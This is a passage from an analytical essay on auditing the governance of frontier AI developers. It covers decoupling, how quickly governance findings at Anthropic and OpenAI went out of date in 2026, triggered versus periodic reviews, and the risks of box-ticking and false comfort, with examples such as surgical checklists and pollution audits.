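In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because investors, regulators and the public expect them, whether or not those structures improve the work. Having the expected departments and procedures makes an organisation legitimate, which helps it attract money and survive. When a procedure would get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it on paper and lets staff work around it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie, because people mostly assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith and avoid looking too closely.

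Michael Power extended the argument to auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had grown rapidly in Britain. He observed that auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, so the organisation learns to produce the records they want. The audit may then have little to do with the real work, or it may come to determine that work, as staff choose whatever is easiest to document. A safety team, for example, could come to favour tests with neat numerical results over open-ended attempts to break a model.

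The White House Accord gives companies an opportunity for decoupling. Each aims to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027, and a board can create a committee in an afternoon. To find out whether the committee matters, an auditor could ask what would have happened differently over the past year without it. When a committee matters, a launch usually moves, a team gets more staff, or an executive has to rewrite a paper. The auditor should also ask the people who prepare the committee's papers whether they have ever changed a plan because they expected it to object, since the minutes don't record that influence.

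A structure adopted partly for appearances may still change what people do. Anthropic hoped that its first scaling policy would encourage competitors to publish similar ones. The company reports that the policy also led its own staff to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because they had to meet the published standard. An auditor could test this account by comparing budgets and staffing before and after the policy took effect.

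### How long a governance finding stays true

Gomez and colleagues expect governance findings to last longest because decision-making structures "change infrequently". The events of 2026 are a hard test for that claim. Suppose an auditor had reported on both OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 January:

| Finding on 31 January 2026 | What happened next | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic promises to hold back models if it can't keep their risks acceptable | Version 3.0 dropped the promise on 24 February | 24 days |
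| OpenAI has one main public framework for severe risks | It published a second on 28 May | 117 days |
| OpenAI's safety and research teams have separate heads | News of the merger came out on 11 July | About 160 days |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer take the final decision on deployment | Version 3.0 kept this rule | Survived the rewrite |
| Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust | The July version kept this rule | Survived five versions |

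The rules on who makes top-level decisions changed little, though Version 3.0 added a veto by requiring both the board and the trust to approve a risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models are already dangerous. Team boundaries, thresholds and promises changed much faster. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in 134 days, an average of 34 days apart, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of 110 days between major model releases. Most of the amendments were small, but a reviewer examining the whole year must establish which version applied to each decision.

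The claim is therefore too broad. Governance findings may still outlast findings about a model, which a new jailbreak can overturn in a day, but an auditor should estimate how long each finding will hold. A finding that the chief executive can override the safety team might hold for years, while a finding that the Preparedness team reports to the Safety Advisory Group might be outdated within months.

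High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year. Suppose changes that would invalidate a particular finding arrive at random, twice a year on average. The chance that the finding is still true t years after the audit is e^(−2t). Averaged over the year between audits, that gives (1 − e^(−2))/2, or 43%. For most of the year, on average, the board would be relying on something out of date. More frequent audits help, but so does a short review after each change. Gomez and colleagues put such reviews at six to eight weeks:

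| Schedule | Share of the time the finding is true | Reviews per year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | 43% | 1 |
| Quarterly audit | 79% | 4 |
| Review completed seven weeks after a change | 79% | About 1.6 |

In this example, triggered reviews keep the finding as current as quarterly audits do, with fewer than half as many reviews. Each review is also narrower, because the auditor looks only at what changed. But triggered reviews work only if somebody notices the change, and a company that calls a reorganisation "streamlining" might not think it worth reporting. The board should therefore list the triggers in advance, and the chief audit executive should decide whether one has occurred. Sensible triggers include a new version of the safety framework, a new holder of a decision right, a change in whom safety staff report to, an override, and a serious incident.

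Some drift has no triggering event that an auditor could date, as when directors gradually stop reading the annexes or testers stop writing down their doubts. A full periodic audit is the better way to catch this. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep assessments of governance and safety culture, reviews after major events, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They also want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when one of them fails. At OpenAI, a finding that assumed a separate head of safety would have lapsed in July, before the next audit.

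Evaluators who work inside the company could notice changes sooner. With an employee's access, they would probably learn of a reorganisation on the day staff did. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to make embedded evaluators part of American law, alongside testing and auditing. But evaluators who spend every day with the same people may stop noticing habits that would surprise a visitor, so a periodic audit by someone else would still be useful.

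### Box-ticking, delay and false comfort

Even a well-timed audit can become a formality. Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, warn that without good standards it could become a "checkbox exercise". Surgical checklists have had mixed results. A 2009 study reported that deaths after surgery in eight hospitals around the world fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff began using a short safety checklist. When Ontario later required the checklist, a study of 101 hospitals found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance, even though the hospitals reported using it in more than 90% of operations.

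Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement, and neither study was a randomised trial. Still, the contrast suggests that a high completion rate is weak evidence that people use a procedure properly. Auditors can best answer the objection by testing the substance of a few steps instead of counting all of them. An auditor will learn more by asking the head of safety why a particular filter was good enough than by collecting 12 signatures.

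Audits also take time from busy staff. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that a review straight after an incident can burden the people trying to contain it. The company can reduce this burden by preserving the logs at once and leaving the interviews until the danger has passed. There is also some evidence against the wider fear that scrutiny slows down a business. Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied workplace safety inspections that California had assigned at random, and reported in 2012 that injuries at inspected firms fell by 9.4%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. Those inspectors could impose fines and were dealing with familiar hazards, so the result may not carry over to AI developers. Some delays are also beneficial, such as when an audit holds up a launch because nobody had approved it.

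False comfort is the most serious of the three objections, because a favourable report can make people less careful than they would have been without one. In August 2012 auditors certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under an international standard for working conditions. A fire there the following month killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Buyers who trusted the certificate were unaware of hazards that a visitor could have found by trying the doors.

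Better audit design can reduce this danger. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

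Nobody can rerun a release meeting, so a governance audit can't be checked the way a second inspector checks a chimney reading, by measuring again the next day. The closest equivalent would be for another auditor, whom the developer did not choose, to repeat a few randomly selected tests on the same records. The invented company's release register would fail such a check as soon as the second auditor compared it with the deployment logs.
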